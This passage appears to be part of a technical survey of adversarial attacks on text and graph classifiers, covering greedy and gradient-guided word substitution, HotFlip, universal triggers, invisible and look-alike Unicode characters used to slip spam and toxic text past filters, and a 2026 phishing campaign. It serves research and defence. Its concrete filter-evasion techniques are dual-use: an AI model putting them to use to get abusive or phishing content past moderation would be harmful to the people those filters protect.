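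The proof that this problem is NP-hard turns any subset-sum problem into an attack. Suppose someone wants to know whether some of the numbers 3, 5 and 8 add up to 11. They build a text with one word per number. Each word's embedding is its number, and its only replacement has the embedding 0. The classifier's output is minus the squared difference between 11 and the sum of the embeddings, and the attacker may replace any number of words. The best attack replaces the word for 5 and reaches an output of 0, which shows that 3 and 8 add up to 11. With a target of 12, no attack would reach 0. A fast method for finding the best attack would therefore solve every subset-sum problem quickly.

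Lei and colleagues state this result for convex classifiers. The output in the example is concave, but their statement is still correct. If $a_i$ is the embedding of word $i$ and $s_i$ its original number, adding a large enough multiple of $(a_i - s_i/2)^2$ for every word makes the output convex and raises it by the same amount for every possible text, so the best attack stays the same.

If the output were a linear function of the embeddings, each word would contribute a separate gain, and the attacker could simply take the $m$ largest. Ranking replacements by gradient alone amounts to assuming this linearity. Lei and colleagues instead make the weaker assumption that $f$ is submodular.

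### The 63% guarantee

Submodularity, or diminishing returns, means that

$$f(A \cup \{i\}) - f(A) \ge f(B \cup \{i\}) - f(B) \quad \text{whenever } A \subseteq B \text{ and } i \notin B$$

A classical result from 1978 by Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher then guarantees greedy search a fixed share of the best possible gain. Compare the greedy set at any stage with the best set $S^*$. Adding all of $S^*$ to the greedy set would close the gap between them. Because of submodularity, the items of $S^*$ would gain at least as much separately as they do together, so at least one of them must close $1/m$ of the gap by itself. Greedy search picks an item at least that good. Each step therefore leaves at most $1 - 1/m$ of the gap, and after $m$ steps

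$$f(S_{\text{greedy}}) - f(\emptyset) \ge \left(1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{m}\right)^m\right)\left(f(S^*) - f(\emptyset)\right)$$

The guaranteed share is 75% for two edits and 67% for five. As the budget grows it approaches $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%.

A small example shows how greedy search can miss the optimal solution. A convolutional text classifier has filters that respond to particular word patterns, and max pooling keeps only each filter's highest response in the text. Suppose there are two filters, whose highest responses both start at 0, and the output is the sum of these two values. Each of three words has one replacement.

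| Words replaced | Filter 1 | Filter 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 1 and 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

With a budget of two, greedy search replaces word 2 first because it has the largest immediate effect. Replacing either of the other words next brings the total gain to 5, while replacing words 1 and 3 gives the best gain, 6. Greedy search therefore gets 83% of the best gain, which is above the guaranteed 75%. Beam search that keeps two candidates would find the best pair, because it would also continue from word 1 or word 3.

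The guarantee applies to the output score, so it does not ensure that the label changes. Suppose the classifier chooses the class the attacker wants when a score is above 0. The original text scores −2 and the best attack reaches +1, a gain of 3. Greedy search is guaranteed to gain only about 1.9, which would leave the score at −0.1 and the label unchanged.

### The theorem for convolutional networks

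Lei and colleagues' first theorem concerns a word-level convolutional neural network (CNN). Filter $j$ computes a weighted sum of the embeddings in each window of $h$ consecutive words, adds a constant and applies an activation function $\phi$. Max pooling gives $\hat{c}_j$, the filter's highest response, and the output is $w' \cdot \hat{c} + b'$. The theorem states that $f$ is submodular under these conditions:

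- The network has no dropout, which switches off random units, and no softmax, which converts scores into probabilities.
- The windows do not overlap.
- All the final weights $w'$ are non-negative.
- The activation function never decreases.
- Every candidate replacement gives every filter a weighted sum at least as high as the original word did.

The proof starts with windows of one word. If a filter's highest response so far is $c$, a replacement with response $v$ raises it by $\max(v - c, 0)$. Earlier edits can only raise $c$, so they can only reduce this gain. The output adds up the filters' highest responses with non-negative weights, so it also has diminishing returns.

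The theorem fails for wider windows. In one counterexample, there is a single window of two words, and each word has one possible replacement. The filter's response is $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$, where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The variables $a$ and $b$ change from 0 to 1 when the attacker replaces the first and second word, respectively. Either edit alone leaves the response at 0, but both together raise it to 1. The second edit therefore helps more than the first, although the example meets every condition on the list.

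In their appendix, Lei and colleagues prove the result for one-word windows, then extend it by treating each wider window as a single unit. The extension covers attacks where each edit affects a different window, but not two edits within the same window. A linear activation would not fix the proof, because if the response were $a + b$ and another window already gave the filter a response of 1, max pooling would still hide the effect of the first edit.

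Greedy search can do very badly in such cases. Suppose two other words in the text each have a replacement that raises a different filter by 0.01. With a budget of two, greedy search chooses those words and gains 0.02, while the best attack gains 1.

A second gap appears when a word has several replacements. The final step of the proof treats the largest possible gain from adding a word as equal to the difference between the best outputs with and without it. The two can differ, because the attacker may want a different replacement for an earlier word once it can change more words. Suppose three filters start at 0 and the output is their sum. Word 1 has two replacements, with responses $(1,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$. Words 2 and 3 have one each, with responses $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$. The best output is 2 whether the attacker can change word 1 alone, words 1 and 2, or words 1 and 3. With all three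 words, the attacker can reach 3 by using the second replacement for word 1. Word 3 therefore adds nothing after word 1 alone, but adds 1 after words 1 and 2.

The theorem holds for one-word windows with one replacement per word, provided the other conditions are met. With several replacements per word, the guarantee is weaker. Most greedy attacks choose a word and its replacement together and then keep both. For one-word windows, the output is submodular in these word-replacement pairs, and a standard theorem guarantees that such a search achieves at least half of the best possible gain.

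Keeping earlier replacements also avoids a lot of computation. Greedy search on $f$ itself would have to consider every combination of replacements for the words in $S$, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the size of $S$.

### The theorem for recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and carries information forward in a hidden state. Lei and colleagues' second theorem covers a network whose hidden state is a single number:

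$$h_t = \phi\left(w h_{t-1} + m^\top v_{t-1} + b\right)$$

Here $v_{t-1}$ is the embedding of the word being read, and $w$, $m$ and $b$ are learned parameters. The output is a constant $u$ times the final state. The theorem states that $f$ is submodular if $w$ and $u$ are positive and $\phi$ is concave and never decreases.

A concave function flattens as its input rises. An edit that helps the attacker raises the hidden state, and each later step passes on part of that increase. When other helpful edits also raise the inputs to those steps, the function is flatter there and passes on less of the increase. For example, let $\phi(z) = \min(z, 1)$, let $w$ and $u$ be 1, and start with a state of 0. If two replacements each raise the input by 0.8, the first lifts the output from 0 to 0.8 and the second lifts it only from 0.8 to 1.

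Having several replacements per word causes no difficulty here, because each word enters the network through the single number $m^\top v$. The replacement with the highest value is best whatever else the attacker changes.

### Which real models the theorems leave out

Few practical networks meet these conditions. ReLU is convex, and sigmoid and tanh are concave only for positive inputs. Recurrent networks normally have many hidden units, and an LSTM also multiplies signals, which can make two edits more effective in combination. CNNs usually use overlapping windows of several words and have both positive and negative final weights. BERT and current language models use attention, in which each word affects how much weight the others receive, and neither theorem covers it.

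Adding a softmax is a less serious problem for the attacker. With two classes, differences of −4, −2 and 0 between the scores correspond to probabilities of 0.02, 0.12 and 0.50, so equal gains in score become increasing gains in probability. But an attacker who sees the probabilities can convert them back into score differences and search on those. The theorem's conditions would then have to hold for these differences.

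The anonymised conference submission, *Discrete Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, claimed submodularity for "some popular neural network text classifiers". The April 2019 version added the qualifier "under simplifying assumption". *Toward Trustworthy AI* (2026) still cites the result, describing it as holding for "certain neural models".

### Using gradients to choose the words

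Lei and colleagues reduce the cost of full greedy search with a gradient-guided version for white-box attacks. Each round has three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the target class's output with respect to each word's embedding, and take the five words whose gradients have the greatest length.
2. Generate every combination of replacements for those words, including the option of leaving some unchanged.
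3. Submit all these texts to the classifier and keep the one with the highest output.

The attack's first step follows the Gauss-Southwell rule from continuous optimisation, which updates the variables with the largest gradients first. A large gradient means the output is sensitive to a word, but the available synonyms may not move the embedding in a useful direction, so the attack tests the actual replacements. It stops when the probability of the target class exceeds 0.7 or it reaches its limit on changed words.

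Testing combinations also helps when two edits work only together, provided the gradient first selects both words. In the two-word window above, $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$ is flat at the starting point, so its gradient is zero and does not favor either word. There can also be many combinations to test. Five words with 14 replacements each produce $15^5 = 759{,}375$ texts, although filters may leave fewer candidates.

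Before changing individual words, the full attack paraphrases whole sentences. A pretrained paraphrasing model proposes up to 15 versions of each sentence. The attack measures their similarity to the original by Word Mover's Distance, the minimum total distance needed to move one sentence's word embeddings onto the other's. It then substitutes the paraphrases that most raise the target output. This stage does not use gradients because a paraphrase can change the number of words, so the gradients would no longer match the word positions.

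If the sentence stage does not reach the threshold, the attack moves on to replacing words. Candidate replacements come from synonym embeddings, and the attack rejects any that differ too much in meaning. For news and reviews, it also rejects candidates that change the text's log-probability under a language model by more than 2. Lei and colleagues dropped this check for emails because they contained too many corrupted words.

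### What the attack achieved

The experiments used an LSTM with 512 hidden units and a CNN with three-word windows. Neither model meets the conditions of the theorems, so the experiments test the attack but not the guarantee. The joint attack could change up to 20% of words. It could also paraphrase 20% of sentences in news and reviews, and 60% in emails. Lei and colleagues compared it with a greedy word attack by Kuleshov and colleagues (2018), which they ran with the same candidate words but allowed to change up to 50% of words. The last column gives accuracy under the joint attack after retraining.

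| Data and model | Accuracy before | Joint attack | Greedy word attack | Joint attack after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, LSTM | 93.3% | 16.5% | 22.8% | 32.7% |
| News, CNN | 93.1% | 35.4% | 70.5% | 40.0% |
| Emails, LSTM | 99.7% | 31.1% | 37.6% | 50.1% |
| Emails, CNN | 99.1% | 48.6% | 63.5% | 54.2% |
| Yelp, LSTM | 96.4% | 30.0% | 29.2% | 46.7% |
| Yelp, CNN | 93.6% | 23.1% | 41.2% | 44.4% |

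The joint attack did more damage in five of the six cases, even though it could change fewer words. Paraphrasing accounts for much of its strength. Against the LSTM on Yelp, changing 10% of words succeeded about 5% of the time, but first paraphrasing 60% of sentences raised the success rate to almost 60%.

To compare the search methods, Lei and colleagues switched off paraphrasing and gave three word attacks the same candidates. The table shows success rates against the CNN, with running times in brackets for the 20% limit. The paper gives no unit for the times, so only their ratios are informative. The gradient method of Gong and colleagues (2018) chooses replacements from a linear estimate without testing each one.

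| Data | Limit on changed words | Greedy by queries | Gradient method | Gradient-guided greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 5% | 26.2% | 9.9% | 39.7% |
| News | 20% | 28.4% (1.46) | 12.8% (0.21) | 45.4% (0.31) |
| Emails | 5% | 5.1% | 0.9% | 12.9% |
| Emails | 20% | 24.9% (0.33) | 3.4% (0.05) | 45.3% (0.09) |
| Yelp | 5% | 12.7% | 4.2% | 20.7% |
| Yelp | 20% | 45.0% (0.21) | 9.1% (0.03) | 55.9% (0.05) |

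At the 20% limit, the gradient-guided attack took about a quarter as long as query-based greedy search and succeeded more often. Part of this advantage comes from Lei and colleagues' unusual choice to leave 5% dropout on during the attack, which made the CNN's output vary randomly. This noise could hide the effect of one replacement, while five replacements together had a clearer effect. The comparison therefore does not show how far greedy search falls short of the optimum on an ordinary classifier, which gives the same output each time.

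Five people then labelled 60 texts, half of them altered, and rated how likely a human was to have written each one. *Discrete Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* reports that the majority vote was correct for 80% of emails and 100% of reviews, with the same rates for original and altered texts. For news, it was correct for 70% of the originals and 50% of the altered articles. If the texts were evenly divided among the three tasks, this is a difference between seven and five articles out of ten, which is too few for a firm conclusion.

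Raters gave original and altered texts similar scores for human authorship. But the original Yelp reviews averaged only 1.93 out of 5, so the raters were poor at recognising human writing. Some edits clearly changed the meaning. In an article about the Brussels bombings, the adversarial attack changed five men who "played a part" into five people who "took a shot".

To test retraining, Lei and colleagues altered a random 20% of the training texts, added the altered versions to the training set with their correct labels, and trained the models again. Accuracy under attack rose for every model. Accuracy on unaltered texts also rose, except for the LSTM on emails, where it fell from 99.7% to 99.5%. The retrained news LSTM still misclassified about two thirds of articles under attack.

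### When returns diminish only approximately

Wang, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Attackability Characterization of Adversarial Evasion Attack on Discrete Data*, tried to extend the guarantee to models that are not submodular. They studied categorical data, in which each feature takes one of several unordered values, such as a diagnosis code in a medical record. Their measure of how far a function departs from submodularity is the submodularity ratio:

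$$\gamma = \min_{S, A} \frac{\sum_{a \in A} \left(f(S \cup \{a\}) - f(S)\right)}{f(S \cup A) - f(S)}$$

The numerator is the sum of the gains from making each edit in $A$ separately, and the denominator is the gain from making them all together. The ratio is at least 1 for a submodular function. Greedy search is guaranteed to achieve at least a fraction $1 - e^{-\gamma}$ of the best possible gain, which is 63% for a ratio of 1, 39% for 0.5 and 10% for 0.1. In the two-word window, the separate gains are 0 and the joint gain is 1, so the ratio is 0 and there is no guarantee.

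Calculating this ratio directly would require checking a vast number of sets, so Wang and colleagues try to bound it using the shape of the classifier's output. For a change of length $d$, the output must lie below its linear approximation by between $\frac{m}{2}d^2$ and $\frac{M}{2}d^2$. (Here $m$ measures curvature, not the budget.) If $m$ is positive, the output is strongly concave, and the main theorem in an anonymised version of *Attackability Characterization of Adversarial Evasion Attack on Discrete Data* gives a ratio of at least $m/M$.

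That bound does not hold for whole edits. Let $b_1$ and $b_2$ be 1 if the attacker makes the first and second edit and 0 otherwise, and let the output be

$$F(b_1, b_2) = b_1 + b_2 + 2b_1b_2 - 1.5\left(b_1^2 + b_2^2\right)$$

This function is strongly concave, with $m = 1$ and $M = 5$, so the ratio should be at least 0.2, but it is 0. Either edit alone lowers the output from 0 to −0.5, while both together raise it to 1. The attacker can decline a harmful edit, so each separate gain counts as 0.

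Wang and colleagues were inspired by a result on feature selection for statistical models, in which each selected feature's coefficient can be any number. If $b_1$ could be any number, the attacker could set it to 1/3 and gain about 0.17. A real edit must change $b_1$ from 0 to 1, which overshoots the peak. This difference does not affect the definition of the ratio or the $1 - e^{-\gamma}$ guarantee, but smoothness and concavity alone do not ensure a useful ratio.

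Wang and colleagues' version of full greedy search tests each possible new edit with every subset of the earlier ones, so the computation grows steeply with the number of edits. They also proposed a faster attack that uses gradients to shortlist new edits, tests only those, and can still drop earlier edits. They tested it on records of computer intrusions, where an LSTM predicts the attacker's next action from 20 earlier steps, and on patient records, where it predicts heart failure. They also trained versions with only positive weights, which should be closer to submodular. The table shows the average number of changes needed, with a shortlist of ten for the two gradient-based attacks.

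| Data and model | Full greedy | Wang and colleagues' attack | Lei and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusions, standard LSTM | 1.00 | 1.52 | 3.86 |
| Intrusions, positive weights | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.40 |
| Patients, standard LSTM | 1.00 | 1.82 | 6.35 |
| Patients, positive weights | 1.00 | 1.47 | 7.67 |

All the attacks in the table succeeded at least 98% of the time. Full greedy search could run for up to an hour per input, and the others for one minute. Lei and colleagues' attack makes more changes with a long shortlist because it changes many features at once. With a shortlist of two on the intrusion data, it needed 1.51 changes against the standard LSTM, compared with 2.12 for Wang and colleagues' attack.

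The positive-weight models were usually easier to fool with few changes, as Wang and colleagues had predicted. Positive weights also lowered accuracy on intrusions from 96.0% to 88.7%, but on patient records by only 0.3 points. These experiments barely test the guarantee for greedy search, because a single edit was enough in almost every case, and greedy search always finds the best single edit by trying them all. The edits also didn't have to preserve the data's meaning, such as whether a sequence of intrusion steps would still work.

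### Later work on categorical data

Bao, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Efficient and Domain-Agnostic Evasion Attack with High-dimensional Categorical Inputs*, replaced most of the greedy search with a method for multi-armed bandits, which are problems of choosing repeatedly among options with unknown average rewards. Their attack, FEAT, treats each feature as an option and how much changing it affects the classifier as the reward. It uses gradients to select the most influential features, then repeatedly changes the one with the highest score, which combines the feature's average reward so far with a bonus for features it has tried less often. It recalculates the gradients after a number of rounds equal to about a third of the budget.

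The computation FEAT needs grows linearly with the number of changed features, and it used between a tenth and a third as much as earlier attacks. Bao and colleagues derive a limit on its regret, the expected shortfall compared with always making the best choice. However, standard bandit methods assume that each option's average reward stays the same, whereas every edit can change the effect of the next. Bao and colleagues found that rewards were roughly stable between gradient calculations but did not prove it.

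Zhou, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Attack-free Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Robustness on Categorical Data*, evaluate classifiers without depending on a particular attack. They use gradients to measure how sensitive a classification is to each feature.

A guarantee for greedy search can also help prove that a classifier is safe. If greedy search is guaranteed at least 63% of the best possible gain and raises a score by 1, no attack with the same budget can raise it by more than about 1.58. An input that needs an increase of 2 to change its label is therefore safe from attacks within that budget. Bao, Han and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding the Robustness Against Evasion Attack on Categorical Data*, propose certifying classifiers by greedy exploration under a mild smoothness condition. Such a proof needs a positive lower bound on the share of the best gain that greedy search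 achieves. Smoothness alone does not guarantee one, since the two-edit function above is smooth but has a submodularity ratio of 0.

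## Using gradients to choose tokens and characters

Lei and colleagues used gradients to decide which words to replace, then tested the replacements on the classifier. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) used gradients to choose both what to replace and what to replace it with. Their white-box attack needs only one forward and one backward pass through the model to estimate the effect of every possible swap of one token for another. They designed it mainly for classifiers that read text one character at a time, so each character is a token.

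### The HotFlip estimate

Let $e_a$ be the embedding of the current token $a$ and $e_b$ the embedding of a possible replacement $b$. If the rest of the text stays the same, the loss depends only on the embedding $e$ at this position. Close to $e_a$, the loss is approximately linear:

$$L(e_b) \approx L(e_a) + (e_b - e_a) \cdot \nabla_e L(e_a)$$

The estimated change in loss from the swap is therefore $(e_b - e_a) \cdot \nabla_e L(e_a)$.

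Suppose the gradient is $(0.5, -1)$ and the current token's embedding is $(1, 0)$. A replacement with embedding $(2, 1)$ changes the embedding by $(1, 1)$, so the estimated change in loss is $1 \times 0.5 + 1 \times (-1) = -0.5$. A replacement with embedding $(1, -1)$ changes it by $(0, -1)$, which gives $0 \times 0.5 + (-1) \times (-1) = +1$. The attacker prefers the second replacement because the goal is to raise the loss.

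The same gradient can be used to score every candidate swap. A text of 280 characters with an alphabet of 69 allows $280 \times 68 = 19{,}040$ single-character swaps, and an attacker without gradients would have to query the model to test each one. HotFlip also handles insertions and deletions, treating each as a series of swaps because the later letters of the word shift by one place.

### When the estimate is wrong

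The estimate can fail when two tokens have embeddings that are far apart. In the example above, suppose the true change in loss is

$$0.5d_1 - d_2 + 2d_1^2 - d_2^2$$

where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the changes in the two coordinates. The first two terms are the HotFlip estimate, and the other two describe how the loss curves. The first replacement actually raises the loss by 0.5, while the second leaves it unchanged, so the estimate ranks them in the wrong order. If both replacements were only a tenth as far away, the true changes would be −0.04 and +0.09, close to the estimates of −0.05 and +0.1. The error typically grows with the square of the distance.

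Making several edits adds another source of error, because each edit can change the effect of the next. HotFlip therefore recalculates the gradient after every edit and uses beam search. With a beam width of 10 and a limit of 28 edits, this takes about 280 forward and 280 backward passes. Testing every swap at every stage would take about 5.3 million queries.

HotFlip still scores each sequence of edits by adding up estimates. It is safer to test a shortlist of replacements on the real model, as Wang and colleagues did. In the example, this would show that the first replacement is better. But it cannot help if the estimate is so poor that the best replacement never reaches the shortlist.

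### What HotFlip achieved

Ebrahimi and colleagues used HotFlip to attack a network that sorts AG's News articles into four topics and builds its representation of each word from the characters. HotFlip was allowed to change up to 10% of the characters in an article. It succeeded on more than 90% of the articles, even when success required the model to be at least 90% confident in the wrong topic. When 50% confidence was enough, it changed an average of 4.2% of the characters. In one article, changing "mood" to "mooP" moved the prediction from "World" to "Sci/Tech".

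HotFlip could not turn a word into another word in the vocabulary, which made a change of meaning less likely. Human readers had a median accuracy of 87.5% on the original articles and 85.7% on the altered ones. Training the classifier on HotFlip's character swaps reduced the attack's success rate from 98.2% to 69.3%.

HotFlip did much worse with whole words than with characters. Ebrahimi and colleagues required each replacement to have a similar embedding and the same part of speech, and counted only attacks that needed one or two swaps. They found adversarial examples for 41 film reviews, or 2% of those the model had classified correctly. The strict rules partly explain this low rate, so it is weak evidence of how well the gradient ranks words.

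### One trigger for many texts

HotFlip starts from scratch for each text, a drawback that *White-to-Black* (2019) points out. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, instead looked for a short sequence of tokens that causes errors when an attacker puts it in front of almost any text. They chose the trigger $t$ that minimises the average loss for a wrong class $\tilde{y}$:

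$$\min_t \; \mathbb{E}_x\left[L(\tilde{y}, f(t; x))\right]$$

Here $f(t; x)$ is the model's output for text $x$ with the trigger in front. The search has four steps:

1. Start with a placeholder such as "the the the" in front of a batch of texts.
2. Average the gradient at each trigger position over the batch.
3. Use the HotFlip estimate to shortlist the tokens that should most reduce the loss for the wrong class.
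4. Test the shortlisted tokens on the model from left to right, keep the best sequences by beam search, and repeat with a new batch.

The fourth step uses the real loss, so it corrects some of the errors in the estimate. The attacker needs gradients to find the trigger but can use it without access to the model.

Against an LSTM that classified film reviews, the search found "zoning tapping fiennes". Adding these three words lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. Another trigger, "comedy comedy blutarsky", lowered accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. Wallace and colleagues had excluded words that express an opinion, so neither trigger should change a review's verdict. Longer triggers worked better, with accuracy on positive reviews at 46% for one added word and 13% for ten.

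They also attacked models that decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. When the second sentence did follow, putting "nobody" in front of it lowered accuracy from about 90% to at most 0.5% on all three models. The search used gradients from only two of these models, so the trigger transferred to the third. Pairs in which the second sentence contradicted the first were harder to attack, with average accuracy drops of 8 to 19 percentage points.

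Some of these changes may not be adversarial examples, since a reader could take "nobody" as a negation that creates a real contradiction. The triggers also matched known biases in the training data, which suggests that the models relied on individual words instead of comparing the two sentences.

### Why one character can matter

A typo can make a tokeniser break a familiar word into fragments. The tokeniser might have a single token for "funding" but split "fundnig" into "fund", "n" and "ig". The model has an embedding for each piece, but the pieces rarely appear together in its training data. The HotFlip estimate does not directly cover this case, because it assumes that one token replaces another and the number of tokens stays the same.

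Models that read individual characters can build a representation for any string, but a typo may move a word's representation close to that of a different word. In the network that Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked, changing "local" to "loral" moved the representation close to those of "moral" and "coral".

In *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2018) describe a method, Greedy Attack, that uses queries instead of gradients. It blanks out each character in turn to see which ones matter most, then tries every letter of the alphabet in those positions. On AG's News, changing five characters reduced a character-based network's accuracy from 90.1% to the level of random guessing, which is 25% for four equally common topics. Human readers classified the altered articles about as accurately as the originals.

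*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Charmer, an attack that also considers insertions and deletions. It adds an empty slot before, between and after the characters, so that "Hello" becomes "_H_e_l_l_o_". Filling a slot inserts a character, and emptying a character's position deletes it. Charmer tests each position by putting a space there, or by deleting the character if it is already a space. It selects the 20 positions with the largest effect, tries every character at each, and keeps the edit that most raises the loss. It then ranks the positions again, because the first edit may have changed which ones matter.

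The table compares Charmer with TextFooler on BERT. The edit columns give the average number of characters that each attack inserted, deleted or replaced. The last three datasets test reasoning about pairs of sentences.

| Dataset | Charmer success | Charmer edits | TextFooler success | TextFooler edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | 98.5% | 3.7 | 79.0% | 53.2 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 100% | 1.5 | 95.2% | 17.2 |
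| MNLI | 100% | 1.1 | 92.3% | 9.8 |
| QNLI | 97.7% | 1.9 | 80.6% | 23.4 |
| RTE | 97.0% | 1.6 | 79.6% | 7.4 |

Measuring changes in characters favours Charmer over attacks that replace words, since replacing one word usually changes several characters. Charmer also has no rule against turning one real word into another, so it could change "hate" to "have" and alter the meaning. A faster version of Charmer succeeded on 93.5% to 97.1% of texts against Llama 2, a 2023 language model with 7 billion parameters.

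Charmer also exposed a weakness in earlier defences against typos. Researchers had tested them against attackers who followed five rules:

- Edit each word at most once.
- Leave the first letter alone.
- Leave the last letter alone.
- Leave words of fewer than four characters alone.
- Use only lowercase English letters.

Before BERT reads a text, one defence gives the same code to words that could be mistaken for each other because of typos. Charmer beat this defence only 1.0% of the time when following all five rules, but 98.1% of the time without the lowercase rule and 88.9% without the first-letter rule, neither of which a spammer has reason to follow.

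### Characters that readers cannot see

Unicode, the standard that gives each character a number, includes characters that take up no space on the screen and different characters that look the same, such as the Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а". In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) used both to change a model's input without visibly changing the text. An invisible character can split a word into pieces, and a look-alike can turn the word into a rare or unknown token.

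They searched for damaging edits with an evolutionary algorithm, using only the model's outputs. They also used control characters that reverse the displayed order of text or hide extra letters. A single edit significantly weakened vulnerable models, and three made most of them useless. Hiding extra letters in "You are a coward and a fool" lowered its toxicity score from 96.8% to 8.2%. *Toxicity Detection towards Adaptability to Changing Perturbations* (2024) reports that look-alike characters reduced the accuracy of OpenAI's moderation service to 50.8%, close to chance.

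These edits also work on products that people use. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) sent altered spam to phones running three filtering apps. They first tested which characters survived delivery and found that invisible and look-alike characters did, but characters that reverse text did not. The table shows how much of the spam each app caught.

| App | Original spam | Invisible characters | Look-alike characters | Space inside a word |
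|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mezo | 89.6% | 42.6% | 41.2% | 47.3% |
| SMS Shield | 78.5% | 45.2% | 42.7% | 51.4% |
| VeroSMS | 79.3% | 46.3% | 40.4% | 54.8% |

An ordinary space did nearly as much damage as an invisible character, although a recipient could notice it.

### The 2026 phishing campaign

Criminals were using invisible characters before most of this research was done. *Fall of Giants* (2021) describes a 2018 phishing attack that hid them in malicious links to get past Microsoft Office 365's security. In September 2026, Microsoft described a much larger case. Its researchers had built a detector for emails with hidden instructions to AI assistants, written in a little-used set of invisible Unicode characters. The detector instead found a phishing campaign whose emails offered business loans and contained no hidden instructions. The senders had put an invisible character inside financial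 words, so the filter received "funding" as "fun" and "ding" with the invisible character between them.

The detector flagged about 21,000 messages on February 8, 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day. Daily volume peaked at 2.37 million. TNW's *An AI hacking trick is now being used to split the word* notes that Microsoft gives both February 11 and February 26 as the date of the peak. The campaign largely stopped at weekends, and its use of the character fell sharply after May 15. About 96% of the flagged volume came from senders with finance-themed domain names using a legitimate marketing service.

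Microsoft reports that its filter flagged over 99% of the messages using layers that did not depend on the invisible character. Some of these layers checked the reputation of senders and links, for example, and some read the text from an image of the email. TNW concludes that the evasion failed. That is reasonable for Microsoft's filter, but the result does not show how the messages fared against filters that rely mainly on text. Even at Microsoft, the remaining messages, under 1%, could have numbered more than 20,000 on the busiest day, although the detector for the character may have caught some of them.

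The attackers needed no gradients or elaborate search because they could reuse one simple edit in millions of emails. But the character is so rare in ordinary email that it made the messages easier to detect. The main legitimate exceptions were the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which contain characters from the same set.

### What normalising text can and cannot undo

Microsoft recommends normalising text before any filter analyses it. Normalisation converts different versions of a text to one standard form, for example by deleting invisible characters. Let $N$ be this conversion, $x$ the original email and $x'$ the altered one. If $N(x') = N(x)$, then

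$$f(N(x')) = f(N(x))$$

for any classifier $f$ that gives the same output for the same input. Once $N$ has turned the altered word back into "funding", the attack has no effect on the prediction, and this amounts to a simple guarantee against that edit.

Replacing "funding" with "financing" is different because both are ordinary words. To remove this edit, $N$ would have to convert both to the same form, and likewise for every other pair of synonyms an attacker might use. But synonyms form chains, such as "funding", "backing", "support" and "help", where each word can mean the next. Merging them all would discard differences that the classifier needs. Even the typo defence that gives similar words the same code lowered BERT's accuracy on unaltered film reviews from 92.4% to 83.9%.

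Training against character edits does not protect a classifier from synonym substitutions. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained BERT on texts with one character changed by Charmer. The success rate of one-character attacks fell from 64.0% to 20.3%, but TextFooler, which replaces words with synonyms, still succeeded 95.2% of the time, the same as before.

Normalisation has limits for characters too. A filter cannot convert every Cyrillic letter to a Latin one if its users write in Russian, and some languages need invisible characters for correct spelling. A visible typo such as "loral" may have several possible corrections. Boucher and colleagues suggested reading the text from an image, which removes differences that nobody can see. However, *When Vision Fails* (2023) found that adding accent marks to letters substantially reduces the accuracy of models that read text this way, even though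 people barely notice the marks.

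## Changing links and features in a graph

False links can mislead a graph neural network because it averages over neighbours. For example, a simple fraud detector might score each account on its own features, then average that score with its neighbours' scores. A positive average means "fraudulent" and a negative one means "honest". A fraudster's account and its two neighbours, both accomplices, each score +1, so the fraudster's average is 1. The fraudster then adds a link to a stranger's account that looks very honest and scores −2, which lowers the average to (1 + 1 + 1 − 2)/4 = 0.25. A second such link lowers it to −0.2, and the detector now labels the fraudster's account honest. Deleting a link to an accomplice instead would have left the average at 1, because the remaining scores would all be 1.

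The detector relies on homophily, treating every link as evidence that two accounts are alike, so adding a link to an unlike account creates false evidence. Deleting a link can only remove evidence, and there is usually little to remove. A typical paper in Cora has about four links to delete but about 2,700 other papers it could be linked to. Deletion does work when a node's label depends on its neighbours. If the fraudster's own score were −0.5, the two accomplices would raise the average to 0.5, and deleting both links would bring it back to −0.5.

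Nodes with many links are harder to attack. With nine accomplices, the scores add up to 10, so five strangers only bring the average to 0 and the fraudster needs a sixth to make it negative. In general, a target with $d$ neighbours that all score +1 needs more than $(d+1)/s$ links to strangers who score $-s$.

A two-layer network averages twice, so an attacker can also influence the target through its neighbours. Suppose the two accomplices have no other links, and the strangers have so many neighbours like themselves that their scores stay near −2 after the first round. Two direct links still change the fraudster's label. An attacker who can edit only the accomplices' links needs five, two for one accomplice and three for the other. The accomplices' scores are then −0.5 and −0.8 after the first round, and the fraudster's score is (1 − 0.5 − 0.8)/3 = −0.1 after the second. An attacker who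 can edit only one accomplice's links cannot succeed with any number of them, because that accomplice's score never falls below −2, which keeps the fraudster's average from falling below 0.

### How Nettack chooses its edits

Nettack, the 2018 attack by Zügner and colleagues, applies this idea to a real GCN and can change features as well as links. Each edit must involve an attacker node, which is the target itself in a direct attack and another node in an influencer attack. The experiments set the budget to the target's number of links plus two. This budget is exactly the number of links the fraudster in the averaging example would need if the strangers scored −1.

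Nettack computes its edits on a surrogate model, a two-layer GCN without the nonlinear function between the layers. The two weight matrices then merge into a single matrix $W$, and the class scores are

$$F = \hat{A}^2 X W, \qquad \hat{A} = \tilde{D}^{-1/2}\tilde{A}\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}$$

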